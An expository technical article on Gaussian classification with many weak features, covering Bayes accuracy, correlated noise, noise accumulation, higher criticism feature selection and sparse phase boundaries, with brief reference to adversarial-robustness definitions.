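# Gaussian classification with many weak features: joint accuracy and adversarial vulnerability

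## What is the model, and how do weak features add up to an accurate classifier?

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of several classes, and a feature is one of the numbers that describe the input. In the two-class Gaussian model, each feature equals a small mean, whose sign depends on the class, plus random noise that may be far larger than the mean. When the noise is that large, a classifier that uses a single feature does barely better than chance, but one that adds up ten thousand features with the right signs may be wrong only about once in seven hundred cases.

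Statisticians use the model to study when researchers can find faint signals among many useless measurements, such as a few relevant genes among thousands. Machine learning researchers use it to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err.

### The model and its vocabulary

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Given the label, the input x is a list of d numbers:

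x = yμ + σz

Here μ is a fixed vector of d means, called the signal vector, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and z holds d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Inputs of class +1 scatter around μ and those of class −1 around −μ. This is usually written x | y ~ N(yμ, σ²I).

Feature i is useful if μᵢ is nonzero and useless otherwise. We write k for the number of useful features and η for their mean when they all share the same one. A useful feature is weak if its mean is small compared with σ.

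We can place the two classes symmetrically around zero without loss of generality, because we can always subtract the midpoint between the class means, as *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) does. Assuming that both classes have the same noise does restrict the model, and assuming that the noise is independent across features restricts it more.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. It equals 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.841 at 1, 0.977 at 2 and 0.9987 at 3. Near zero it rises by roughly 0.4 per unit of t, so a small t gives an accuracy only slightly above one half.

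A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total, sign(wᵀx). The Bayes classifier is the best possible rule given exact knowledge of the distribution. Its error, the Bayes error, is the lowest any classifier can achieve, however much data or computing it uses. Per-feature accuracy is the accuracy of the best rule that uses one feature, and joint accuracy is the accuracy of the best rule that uses all of them.

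Defining adversarial examples requires a measure of how far an input has moved. For a change δ, the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single feature, and the ℓ0 norm ‖δ‖₀ is the number of features changed (though it is not strictly a norm). The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed size of δ in the stated norm. The choice of norm matters a lot in high dimension. For example, a change of 0.03 to each of 10,000 features has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of 3 and an ℓ0 norm of 10,000.

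Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an adversary who knows the classifier makes the worst change within the budget to each input. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the same definition in terms of errors, where an input counts as an error if any point in the permitted region around it receives the wrong label.

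### From the likelihood ratio to the best classifier

Since the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the best answer is whichever label makes the observed x more probable. The density of x under label y is proportional to exp(−‖x − yμ‖₂² / 2σ²). Dividing the density for +1 by the density for −1 and taking logarithms gives

log [p(x | +1) / p(x | −1)] = (‖x + μ‖₂² − ‖x − μ‖₂²) / 2σ² = 2μᵀx / σ².

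Expanding the squares cancels the terms ‖x‖₂² and ‖μ‖₂² and leaves only the cross term, so the log ratio is positive exactly when μᵀx is positive. The Bayes classifier is therefore sign(μᵀx), a linear classifier that weights each feature by its mean μᵢ. Useless features have mean zero, so they get weight zero. Because the noise is independent across features, every other feature adds 2μᵢxᵢ/σ² to the log odds, whatever the values of the rest.

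To find the accuracy, suppose the true label is +1. Then μᵀx has a normal distribution with mean ‖μ‖₂² and standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂, and the classifier is right when μᵀx comes out positive. That happens with probability

Φ(‖μ‖₂² / σ‖μ‖₂) = Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ).

The case y = −1 is the mirror image. For someone restricted to feature i the same argument gives Φ(|μᵢ|/σ).

A linear classifier with weight vector w has accuracy Φ(wᵀμ / σ‖w‖₂), which is largest when w points along μ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* (Donoho and Jin, 2008) derives the same weights, up to scale, by maximising the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score. These weights also implement the likelihood ratio test.

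The gap between per-feature and joint accuracy comes from how ‖μ‖₂ is built. Its square is a sum of squares, so

(‖μ‖₂/σ)² = (μ₁/σ)² + (μ₂/σ)² + … + (μ_d/σ)².

Each feature adds the square of its own signal-to-noise ratio to the classifier's squared signal-to-noise ratio. This contribution may be tiny, but it is never negative, and the total can keep growing as features are added. If there are only k useful features, all with mean η, the classifier amounts to adding them up. The sum has signal kη and noise with standard deviation √k·σ, because independent errors partly cancel and their variances add. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √k·η/σ, and the joint accuracy is Φ(√k·η/σ).

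### Ten thousand weak features

With d = 10,000 features, all useful, each with mean η = 0.03 and noise σ = 1, the signal in any one feature is 3% of the noise. A single feature therefore gives an accuracy of Φ(0.03), or 51.2%. The signal vector across all the features has length √10,000 × 0.03 = 3, so the joint accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%.

| Features used | Signal in the sum | Noise in the sum | Accuracy |
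|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 31.6 | 82.9% |
| 6,000 | 180 | 77.5 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 99.87% |

Accuracy improves slowly at first. A classifier using 100 features misclassifies almost four inputs in ten. It needs about 1,800 features to reach 90% accuracy and about 6,000 to reach 99%. Adding the remaining 4,000 reduces the error rate from one in 100 to one in 740.

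The same effect appears in the log odds. A single feature shifts them towards the true label by 0.0018 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so it shifts them towards the wrong label almost half the time. Summed over all 10,000 features, the shift has an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 6, so the classifier is wrong only when the total falls more than three standard deviations below its average. When the total equals its average, the odds in favour of the true label are e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to one.

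A cruder rule, which takes the sign of each feature and goes with the majority, works nearly as well. On average 5,120 of the 10,000 signs are right, with a standard deviation of 50, so the majority is correct about 99.2% of the time. The Bayes rule reaches 99.87% because it also uses the sizes of the features. The small difference suggests that the accuracy comes almost entirely from pooling many independent features and depends little on the exact form of the Bayes rule.

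The classifier depends only on where an input falls along the line through the two class centres, μ and −μ. The centres are 6 units apart, and the noise along any line fixed in advance has standard deviation 1, so the classes overlap little. A typical input lies about 100 units from its own centre, because it has noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 10,000 directions. But almost all of that noise is in the 9,999 directions perpendicular to the line, where it has no effect on the answer.

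All of this assumes that μ is known. Equal positive means make the task look easier than it is, because the right rule is then just to add up the features. If half of the means were −0.03 and we didn't know which, adding up the features would do no better than chance.

### What "sparse" means

A signal vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero, but it can still have many nonzero entries. Donoho and Jin give the example of 10,000 features, of which 100 are useful. They reasoned from fields such as genomics, where researchers measure everything because they cannot tell in advance what will matter, and where reported misclassification rates stay fairly high. They argue that the useful features in such data may be numerous, yet make up a small share of the total and be individually quite weak.

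Ingster, Pouet and Tsybakov (2009), in *Sparse classification boundaries*, formalize the distinction by letting the number of useful features grow like d^(1−β), with β between 0 and 1. The fraction that is useful, d^(−β), then shrinks towards zero while the number keeps rising. At β = 1/2, a problem with 10,000 features has about 100 useful ones (1%), and a problem with a million features has about 1,000 (0.1%). For someone who knows which features are useful, the error tends to zero as d grows if the number of useful features times their squared mean grows without bound, and tends to chance if that product tends to zero. This follows from the formula Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ), because the product, k·η², is the squared length of μ.

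For fixed σ, joint accuracy depends only on the length ‖μ‖₂, so very different signals can produce the same accuracy. With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 3, joint accuracy is 99.87% whether the classifier uses one feature with mean 3, nine features with mean 1 (84.1% accurate individually), 100 features with mean 0.3 (61.8% individually), or the 10,000 features of the running example (51.2% individually).

The cases differ when features are removed or μ is not fully known. Deleting the one strong feature lowers accuracy to 50%, while deleting any 100 of the 10,000 weak ones lowers it only from 99.87% to 99.86%. In the case with 100 useful features out of 10,000, suppose someone knows that all useful means are positive but not which features have them, and so adds up all the features. The signal in the sum is 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the noise is √10,000 = 100, so the accuracy is Φ(0.3), or 61.8%, the same as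 using one useful feature alone. The 9,900 useless features add only noise, which cancels the gain from pooling. When all 10,000 features are useful, the same simple sum is optimal.

Jin and Ke (2014) observe in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* that most work on sparse signals concerned effects that are rare but individually strong. With such effects, a researcher can pick out the useful features one at a time and then work with those. When effects are both rare and weak, no single difference between the groups stands out, so the researcher has to combine the differences to detect anything.

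### When the noise is correlated

The derivation leaned on independent noise at every step, and real measurements are rarely independent. Genes act in groups, and neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. To allow for this, replace σ²I by a general covariance matrix Σ, which holds the noise variance of each feature on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, the extent to which the noise in each pair of features moves together. The Bayes classifier then has weights Σ⁻¹μ, a result that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, and its accuracy, which Fan and colleagues write out, is

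Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)).

With Σ = σ²I, this is Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ) again. The general formula can be derived by changing coordinates to Σ^(−1/2)x, which makes the noise independent with unit variance and turns the signal vector into Σ^(−1/2)μ. The change of coordinates doesn't affect accuracy on unaltered inputs, but it matters for an adversary because a limit on the change to each original feature is no longer a limit on each new coordinate.

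Now give the running example a small flaw. Let the noise in every pair of features have correlation ρ = 0.01, far too little to notice in a scatter plot of two features. With unit variances and equal means the formula becomes

μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = dη² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ) = 9 / 100.99,

and the accuracy drops from 99.87% to Φ(0.30), about 62%.

Accuracy levels off because each feature's noise is the sum of a private part and 0.1 times a common disturbance that enters all features alike. Averaging over many features removes the private parts but leaves the signal, which is 0.03 in the direction of the true class, and the common disturbance, which has standard deviation 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore can't exceed 0.3, however many features are added. At this correlation, a thousand features give 61.3% accuracy, ten thousand give 61.7%, and infinitely many would give 61.8%. Adding up the features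 is still the best possible rule here, so the loss of accuracy is a rise in the Bayes error itself.

The classifier can tolerate only a tiny amount of shared noise, and less as the number of features grows. In the variance of a sum of d features, the independent noise contributes about d and a pairwise correlation of ρ contributes about d²ρ, so a correlation of 1/d is enough to double the variance. In the running example, that correlation is 0.0001.

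It would be wrong to conclude that correlation always hurts. Fan and colleagues work through the case of two features with unit variance and correlation ρ, where

μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = (μ₁² + μ₂² − 2ρμ₁μ₂) / (1 − ρ²).

If the means have opposite signs, positive correlation always raises accuracy. The noise pushes both features the same way while the signal pushes them apart, so subtracting one feature from the other cancels much of the noise and keeps the signal. If the means have the same sign and unequal sizes, accuracy falls as ρ grows from zero until ρ reaches the ratio of the smaller mean to the larger, then rises.

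A feature with no signal can help in the same way. When μ₂ = 0, the expression becomes μ₁²/(1 − ρ²). With μ₁ = 1, the useful feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. Adding a feature with no signal whose noise has correlation 0.9 with the useful feature's noise raises the accuracy to 98.9%. On its own, the extra feature contains no information about the class, but the classifier can use it to estimate and subtract most of the noise in the useful one. If the noise were independent, the extra feature would not improve accuracy.

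If every pair of features has the same correlation and k of the d features are useful, with equal means, the correlation improves accuracy exactly when it is negative or exceeds (k − 1)/(d − 1). This condition is due to the statistician W. G. Cochran, and *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (Gaynanova, Booth and Wells, 2013) applies it to sparse signals. In the running example k equals d, so the threshold is 1 and every positive correlation lowers accuracy. With 100 useful features out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.0099. The correlation that sharply lowers accuracy in the first case therefore does not lower it in the second, as the accuracies below show (all with unit variance and ‖μ‖₂ = 3).

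| Common correlation | 10,000 useful features | 100 useful features, used alone | 100 useful features with the 9,900 useless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 0.0001 | 98.3% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| 0.01 | 61.7% | 98.3% | 99.87% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 81.8% | 99.92% |

The last two columns differ because the useless features reveal the common disturbance. *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2011) shows more generally that, under correlated noise, the best rule on all features outperforms the best rule on the useful ones alone. Fan and colleagues found that a few useless features provide much of this benefit. In a calculation with 1,000 equally correlated features, ten of them useful, adding ten useless features to the ten useful ones brought the error close to that of the best rule on all 1,000.

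The effect of shared noise on accuracy depends on whether the noise lies along the signal vector. If it does, it shifts the features in the same pattern as a change of class, so the classifier cannot tell the two apart and averaging cannot remove the noise. Shared noise in any other pattern leaves the classifier some signal it can use.

Which kind real systems have is an empirical question. Neuroscientists have studied it in populations of nerve cells, where each cell is a feature and the label is which of two similar images an animal is viewing. Their usual measure of information is proportional to μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which would grow in proportion to the number of cells if the noise were independent. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* recorded hundreds of cells in the visual cortex of mice and found signs of a ceiling,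 as in the example with ρ = 0.01.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, dispute the ceiling. They analysed recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 cells in each of five mice and found that the largest noise components overlap with the signal, but too little to cap the information. In the mouse they describe most fully, information grows roughly as the number of cells to the power 0.52. At that rate, doubling the argument of Φ takes about fifteen times as many cells, compared with four times as many under independence. The claim that growth never stops deserves some caution because it is extrapolated from fitted power laws. Both studies find that correlation makes pooling much less efficient than the independent model predicts.

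In the Gaussian model, a signal spread evenly over thousands of features therefore gives near-perfect accuracy only if the noise along that same pattern stays small. Checking the features in pairs is a poor way to test this, because correlations of 0.0001 are enough to affect accuracy.

### Two literatures on one model

The statistical line of work begins with a practical problem, which is that a gene chip measures thousands of features per patient while a study may enrol only dozens or hundreds of patients. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Higher criticism thresholding*, asked how to select features when useful ones are rare and weak. They proposed a rule, higher criticism, that sets the cut-off using the test results for all the features. In this setting μ is unknown and the difficulty is learning it, but no adversary alters the inputs.

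In *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features*, Moryoussef and Kipnis (2026) extend the model to many classes, where a feature is useless if it has the same distribution in every class. They find that the two-class theory still applies when the number of classes is fixed, but that the problem becomes strictly harder when that number grows with the logarithm of the number of features. They test on real gene expression, metabolite and small RNA data.

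Researchers studying adversarial examples adopted this model because it is simple. Large neural networks misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice, and it was unclear whether the networks, the training methods or the data were responsible. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the model's simplicity is a strength. They say that if classifiers with high standard accuracy are already vulnerable on a mixture of two Gaussians, the same vulnerability in neural networks should not be surprising. They set the length of μ to √d and let σ grow as fast as d^(1/4), up to a constant. With d = 10,000 and σ = 10, a typical feature alone gives 54% accuracy, while a classifier that uses all the features is almost never wrong. Other researchers add one reliable feature to the many weak ones to study how much accuracy is lost when a classifier is made robust.

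*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) also uses Gaussian data but studies a different learner, the linear transformer, which is a simplified version of the network behind current language models. It receives a few labelled examples of a new Gaussian task and must classify another input that an adversary has moved by a bounded ℓ2 distance. The covariance Σ can be general, so the target without an adversary is again the classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ.

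The two literatures define "weak" slightly differently. Donoho and Jin call a feature weak when it is hard to detect in the training sample. They measure this by √n·η, where n is the number of training examples, η is the feature's mean and the noise has unit variance, and they count values between 2 and 4 as weak. For a feature with a mean of 0.3, √n·η is 3 with 100 examples and 30 with 10,000. The larger sample makes the feature easy to find, but its classification accuracy stays at 61.8%. Work on adversarial examples instead compares the mean with the perturbation budget, so more data does not make a weak feature any stronger.

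## When can the weak features be learned from data?

More training examples make a weak feature easier to detect, but they don't make it more predictive. Averaging a feature over n labelled examples, with its sign flipped for class −1, estimates μᵢ with a standard error of σ/√n. The mean μᵢ of a useful feature is therefore √n·|μᵢ|/σ standard errors from zero.

In the running example (10,000 features with mean 0.03 and noise 1), each feature's mean is 0.3 standard errors from zero with 100 training examples, and its estimate has the right sign 62% of the time. Reaching three standard errors takes 10,000 examples. A classifier can become accurate well before that because it combines all the features, so many of the individual estimates can be wrong.

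### The price of estimating the means

The simplest learner uses the estimates as if they were the true means. It computes

μ̂ = (1/n)(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

and outputs sign(μ̂ᵀx). A linear classifier with weights w has accuracy Φ(wᵀμ / σ‖w‖₂), so the question is what happens to this ratio when w = μ̂. The estimate equals μ plus independent noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. In the product μ̂ᵀμ this noise mostly cancels, which leaves about ‖μ‖₂². In the length of μ̂ it can't cancel, because squares are never negative, and the d coordinates together add about σ²d/n to ‖μ̂‖₂². The accuracy is therefore approximately

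Φ(‖μ‖₂² / (σ√(‖μ‖₂² + σ²d/n))).

With unlimited data the term σ²d/n vanishes and the formula returns the Bayes accuracy, Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ). In the running example it gives the following.

| Training examples | Standard errors from zero, per feature | Estimated signs that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 54% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 62% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

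With 1,000 examples, the learner gets the sign wrong for about 1,700 of the 10,000 features but still classifies 98% of new inputs correctly. The errors are spread over independent features, and the features with correct signs outweigh them.

When data are scarce, σ²d/n is much larger than ‖μ‖₂² and the accuracy is close to Φ(√(n/d)·‖μ‖₂²/σ²). For a signal vector of fixed length, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy then grows in proportion to d. This accuracy is for unaltered inputs only, and a robust classifier can need considerably more data.

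### Noise accumulation

The d in that formula counts every feature, useful or not. Suppose there are a million features, of which 10,000 are useful with mean 0.03 as before, and 10,000 training examples. Someone who knows μ gives the useless features zero weight and still classifies with 99.87% accuracy. But the learner gives each of the 990,000 useless features a small random weight, and d/n is 100, as it was with 10,000 features and 100 examples. Accuracy is again about 81%, so the hundredfold increase in data only offsets the useless features. The 2009 review *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* notes that the signal stops growing once a classifier includes all the useful features, while the penalty for using every feature grows as √d.

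Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, called this effect noise accumulation and proved a bound on the resulting error. The bound reduces to the formula above when the classes are of equal size and the noise is independent. A learner's accuracy can therefore approach that of random guessing even on a problem that is solvable in principle. With 100 million features, a signal vector of length 10σ and 100 examples, the Bayes classifier is essentially never wrong, but the learner's accuracy is Φ(0.1), or 54%.

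They also proved that projecting the data onto a random direction gives an error that tends to one half. In the running example, a random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically picks up a signal of only about 3/√10,000 = 0.03, no more than a single feature provides. Only directions close to μ are useful, and finding one requires data.

An earlier result seems to show the opposite. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, compared two ways of learning a linear classifier when features far outnumber examples. Fisher's rule estimates the means and the whole covariance matrix. The independence rule, also known as naive Bayes, estimates the means and variances but ignores the correlations. They proved that as d/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to one half, while that of the independence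 rule stays below a constant less than one half as long as the correlation matrix is well behaved.

Fisher's rule fails because n examples reveal variation in at most about n directions. When the noise is independent, those directions are random and contain only about n/d of the squared length of μ. With 10,000 features and 100 examples that is 1%, so the rule would reach at most about 62% accuracy in the running example even if it were given μ exactly. The independence rule loses accuracy by ignoring correlation, but the loss is limited by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix (the noise variances along its most and least noisy directions). Bickel and Levina put this ratio very roughly at 30 for a well-known set of leukaemia data. At that ratio, the independence rule would still reach at least 86% accuracy on a problem with 99.87% Bayes accuracy.

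The independence rule avoids noise accumulation in their theorem because they assume that the means decay along a known ordering of the features. This lets a statistician shrink the later estimates towards zero and make the total estimation error vanish. A signal spread evenly over 10,000 features, or hidden at unknown places among a million, has no such ordering. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and Fan and Fan's is the relevant one for many weak features.

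### Selecting features

The obvious remedy is to drop features that look useless. In the million-feature example, the estimate for each useful feature is on average three standard errors from zero, so a cut-off at three standard errors keeps half of them. It also keeps 0.27% of the useless ones by chance. A classifier that gives the remaining features equal weights with their estimated signs uses 5,000 useful features and about 2,670 useless ones. The signal in the sum is 5,000 × 0.03 = 150, the noise is √7,670 ≈ 88, and the accuracy is Φ(1.71), or 96%.

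| Cut-off (standard errors) | Useful features kept | Useless features kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,413 | 45,045 | 86% |
| 2.5 | 6,915 | 12,295 | 93% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 2,673 | 96% |
| 3.5 | 3,085 | 461 | 94% |
| 4 | 1,587 | 63 | 88% |
| 5 | 228 | 1 | 67% |

The gain comes from the cut-off. Equal weights without a cut-off give 62% accuracy, worse than the 81% from weighting by the estimated means, because they ignore the sizes of the estimates. A cut-off as strict as five standard errors also does badly. Almost every feature it selects is useful, but it excludes 98% of the useful features.

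With 40,000 examples, the useful features are easy to select. Each has a mean six standard errors from zero, so a cut-off at 4.5 standard errors keeps 93% of them and about seven useless ones, giving an accuracy of 99.8%. Fan and Fan show more generally that a standard two-sample t-test finds every useful feature and no useless one, with probability tending to one, if the smallest useful mean shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3) and the number of features is not too large. The standard error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so the means of these features grow relative to it as n increases.

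Even when we know exactly which features are useful, using all of them may reduce accuracy because, as Fan and Fan point out, a weak feature can add more estimation noise than signal. The accuracy formula shows that if estimation noise dominates and the classifier weights features by their estimated means, adding a feature helps only when its squared mean exceeds about half the average squared mean of the features already included. Fan and Fan's method therefore ranks the features by t-statistic and chooses how many to keep by minimising an estimated bound on the classification error.

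### The boundary between possible and impossible

How weak can the useful features be before no method of selection works? Donoho and Jin made this question precise with a model in which rarity and weakness are both tied to the number of features. Each feature is useful with probability d^(−β), so there are about d^(1−β) useful ones. Each useful mean satisfies

√n·η/σ = √(2r log d),

where r measures strength and log is the natural logarithm. This scale is natural because the largest of d pure-noise estimates stands about √(2 log d) standard errors from zero. At r = 1, a typical useful feature only just reaches the height of the luckiest useless one. With a million features, that height is 5.3 standard errors. The number of examples grows as n = d^θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

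Fan, Jin and Yao (2013), in *Optimal classification in sparse Gaussian graphic model*, divide the possibilities by how rare the useful features are:

- If β is below (1 − θ)/2, useful features are so common that classification can succeed when they are far too faint to find. Selection is then both impossible and unnecessary.
- If β lies between (1 − θ)/2 and 1 − θ, the features are rare and weak, and success depends on selecting them well.
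- If β is above 1 − θ, classification requires features so strong that they stand out individually.

The results for common but faint features depend on knowing the signs of the useful means. Ingster and colleagues assume these means are all positive, so a plain sum of all the features works once d^(1/2−β)·η/σ grows without limit, regardless of the number of examples. *High Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Wang, Wu and Yao, 2021) also gives every feature the same weight when the data are too few to locate the useful ones. If the signs are unknown, the learner has to estimate them, and the formula for estimated means applies again.

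In the rare and weak regime there is a sharp boundary, which Jin and Ke state as follows. As d grows, the error of a suitable classifier tends to zero if r exceeds the boundary, and the error of every classifier trained on the data tends to at least one half if r falls below it. The boundary has two pieces:

- r = β − (1 − θ)/2, for β between (1 − θ)/2 and 3(1 − θ)/4;
- r = (√(1 − θ) − √(1 − θ − β))², for β between 3(1 − θ)/4 and 1 − θ.

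A rough count of the selected features explains both pieces. If the cut-off is √(2q log d) standard errors, with q larger than r, then about d^(1−q) useless features and d^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) useful ones pass it, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each useful feature has a mean of about σd^(−θ/2), because n = d^θ. The resulting classifier's signal-to-noise ratio is the number of useful features kept, times η/σ, divided by the square root of the total number kept.

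If useless features make up most of the selection, this ratio is d raised to the power

1/2 − β + q/2 − (√q − √r)² − θ/2.

The best cut-off is q = 4r, twice as far out as a typical useful feature, and the power is then r − β + (1 − θ)/2, which is positive exactly when r lies above the first piece. Rarer features must also be stronger. For them, the best cut-off is where the numbers of useful and useless features are about equal, because at q = 4r the useful ones would already outnumber the useless ones, making that cut-off needlessly strict. The classifier then succeeds if it keeps more useful features than there are training examples, which gives the second piece.

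More data relative to d means a larger θ, which raises the boundary for r at any given β. This is because a mean that is a given number of standard errors from zero is smaller when there are more examples, so the feature contributes less to the classification. More data still help, because for a fixed mean r grows in proportion to n, while the boundary depends only on the logarithm of n.

That calculation concerns classifiers that threshold the features one at a time, but the impossibility results apply to every method. According to Moryoussef and Kipnis, Jiashun Jin proved in 2009 that no trained classifier succeeds below the boundary when the useful features are placed at random. Ingster and colleagues independently found the same curve for the slightly different task of telling a sparse signal from pure noise. They judge each rule by its error on the least favourable signal vector of the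 given sparsity. Success by this standard is a stronger guarantee than success in Jin's sense, because the same rule must work for every placement of the useful features, but Jin's impossibility result is stronger than theirs because it covers typical placements as well as the worst.

For a fixed number n of training examples, the boundary in Ingster and colleagues' formula depends on n + 1 rather than n, because the input to be classified may itself contain the signal and so counts as one more observation. With no training examples, the problem becomes detecting whether a single noisy vector contains any sparse signal, and the boundary for detection is the same curve. Ingster and colleagues also cite a result of Hall and colleagues that minimum-distance classifiers, which assign an input to the nearest class, succeed only if β is below 1/2, and conclude that such classifiers cannot be optimal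 for rarer features.

At the other extreme, once n is of order d^(1−β)·log d or more, the condition for success is the same as if μ were known. In the million-feature case, this is on the order of 138,000 examples.

The boundary is sharp only in the limit of large d. In the million-feature example with 10,000 training examples, β and 1 − θ both equal 1/3, which is at the edge of the rare and weak regime. The boundary there approaches r = 0.333. The example has r = 0.326, slightly on the impossible side, yet simple thresholding reaches 96% accuracy. At realistic sizes the change from failure to success is gradual, so the curve is more useful for seeing how the requirements scale than for predicting whether a particular problem is solvable.

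Jin and Ke state a theorem that allows noise to be correlated across features without moving the boundary, provided that each row of the inverse covariance matrix has few nonzero entries and the noise variance in every direction stays bounded. The second condition excludes a small disturbance common to all features, like the one that cut accuracy from 99.87% to 62% in the running example, because its variance along the signal grows in proportion to d.

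### Higher criticism thresholding

The best cut-off depends on β and r, which nobody knows in practice. Higher criticism thresholding chooses it from the data. With independent noise, the procedure is:

1. For each feature, compute the z-score, √n·μ̂ᵢ/σ, which is the estimated mean in standard errors.
2. Convert it to a p-value πᵢ, the probability that a useless feature would stand at least as far from zero.
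3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, π₍₁₎ to π₍d₎.
4. For each position i, compute HC(i) = √d·(i/d − π₍ᵢ₎) / √((i/d)(1 − i/d)).
5. Find the position with the largest score among the smallest 10% of p-values, and use the z-score at that position, ignoring its sign, as the cut-off.
6. Keep the features at or beyond the cut-off, weight them by +1 or −1 according to their estimated signs, and classify by the sign of the sum.

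Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the formula in step 4 by √d gives approximately (i − dπ₍ᵢ₎)/√i. If every feature were useless, about dπ₍ᵢ₎ of them would pass the cut-off, so the numerator is the excess over chance, which approximates the number of useful features kept. The denominator is the square root of the total number kept. Higher criticism therefore estimates the signal-to-noise ratio of the classifier that each cut-off would produce, up to the constant factor η/σ. In the million-feature example, the score at three standard errors is (7,673 − 2,700)/87.3, or about 57. Multiplying this by 0.03 gives 1.71, the signal-to-noise ratio that yields the 96% accuracy.

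Jin and Ke report that wherever classification is possible, the ratio of this cut-off to the best one tends to one, and the error tends to zero. Weighting the kept features differently, for example by soft thresholding (which shrinks every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount), usually changes the error little.

For correlated noise, Fan, Jin and Yao multiply the vector of z-scores by the inverse covariance matrix before applying the threshold. In one example, features are correlated in pairs, each pair contains at most one useful feature, and the inverse covariance matrix has an off-diagonal entry of 0.6. Thresholding the raw scores in this example gives 80% of the signal-to-noise ratio that their method achieves, and making the noise independent before thresholding gives 95%.

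Higher criticism departs from the usual advice on selecting features, which is to keep the false discovery rate (the expected share of useless features among those selected) below perhaps 5% or 10%. That limit makes sense for a biologist who will test each selected gene in the laboratory. Classification accuracy, however, depends on the number of useful features kept divided by the square root of the total kept, so doubling the number of useful features is worthwhile even if the total nearly quadruples.

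In one example, there are a million features, 1,000 of them useful with mean 0.215, and only 100 training examples. Someone who knew the useful features would almost never err, because the signal vector has length 6.8. But each useful feature's mean is only 2.15 standard errors from zero, and weighting all the features by their estimated means gives 68% accuracy. Keeping only features whose estimated means are far enough from zero raises accuracy to 79% at the best cut-off, about 3.3 standard errors. This keeps about 125 useful features and 966 useless ones. Reducing the useless share from nearly 90% to 10% would require a cut-off of about 5.4 standard errors. On average, fewer than one feature would pass, so the classifier would do little better than guessing.

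Donoho and Jin identified a region of the phase diagram where the share of useless features in the best selection tends to one. By the rough count above, this is the region where r is below β/3. The useless features do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can also exploit their weights.

Classifying well is easier than identifying the useful features. In the example with 1,000 useful features and 100 training examples, β is 1/2 and θ is 1/3, so the classification boundary is at r = 1/6, or 2.15 standard errors. According to results collected by Jin and Ke, recovering most of the useful features requires r above β, which is 3.7 standard errors here, and recovering exactly the right set requires r above (1 + √(1 − β))², or 9.0 standard errors. Between 2.15 and 3.7 standard errors, a classifier can in principle become accurate even though no method can recover most of the useful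 features.

### More than two classes

With many classes, a feature can be useful without separating any particular pair of them well. Moryoussef and Kipnis model this by giving each useful feature a random pattern of means across C classes, with a fixed total size. They compute a p-value for each feature with the analysis of variance F-test, a standard test for differences among several group means, and then select features by higher criticism as before. They call this selection step Diversity Pursuit Higher Criticism Thresholding. They assign a new input to the class whose estimated means have the largest inner product with it on the selected features.

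The two-class boundary still applies if the number of classes, C, grows more slowly than log d. If C grows like 2s·log d, the boundary rises with s. The F-test sums squared differences over C − 1 independent comparisons. In the model, the signal in the sum stays at 2r log d, while the noise has a standard deviation of √(2(C − 1)), so each extra class makes a useful feature harder to detect.

The new boundary comes from the same maximisation over q as the two-class one, with θ = 0 and a larger penalty in place of (√q − √r)². It has no simple closed form, but for large s it approaches √(2s) times the square root of the two-class boundary. At β = 3/4 and s = 1/2 (about eight classes when there are 2,000 features), the boundary is r ≈ 0.60, compared with 0.25 for two classes. So the squared strength of the useful features must be about 2.4 times as large.

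Below the boundary, Moryoussef and Kipnis prove that no classifier beats the chance accuracy of 1/C in the limit. They do this by showing that the training data and the new input together have nearly the same distribution whichever class the input belongs to. Above the boundary, their method's error tends to zero, but the proof requires n to grow more slowly than any power of d. The two-class theorem covers sample sizes that grow as a power of d, but they leave that case open for many classes.

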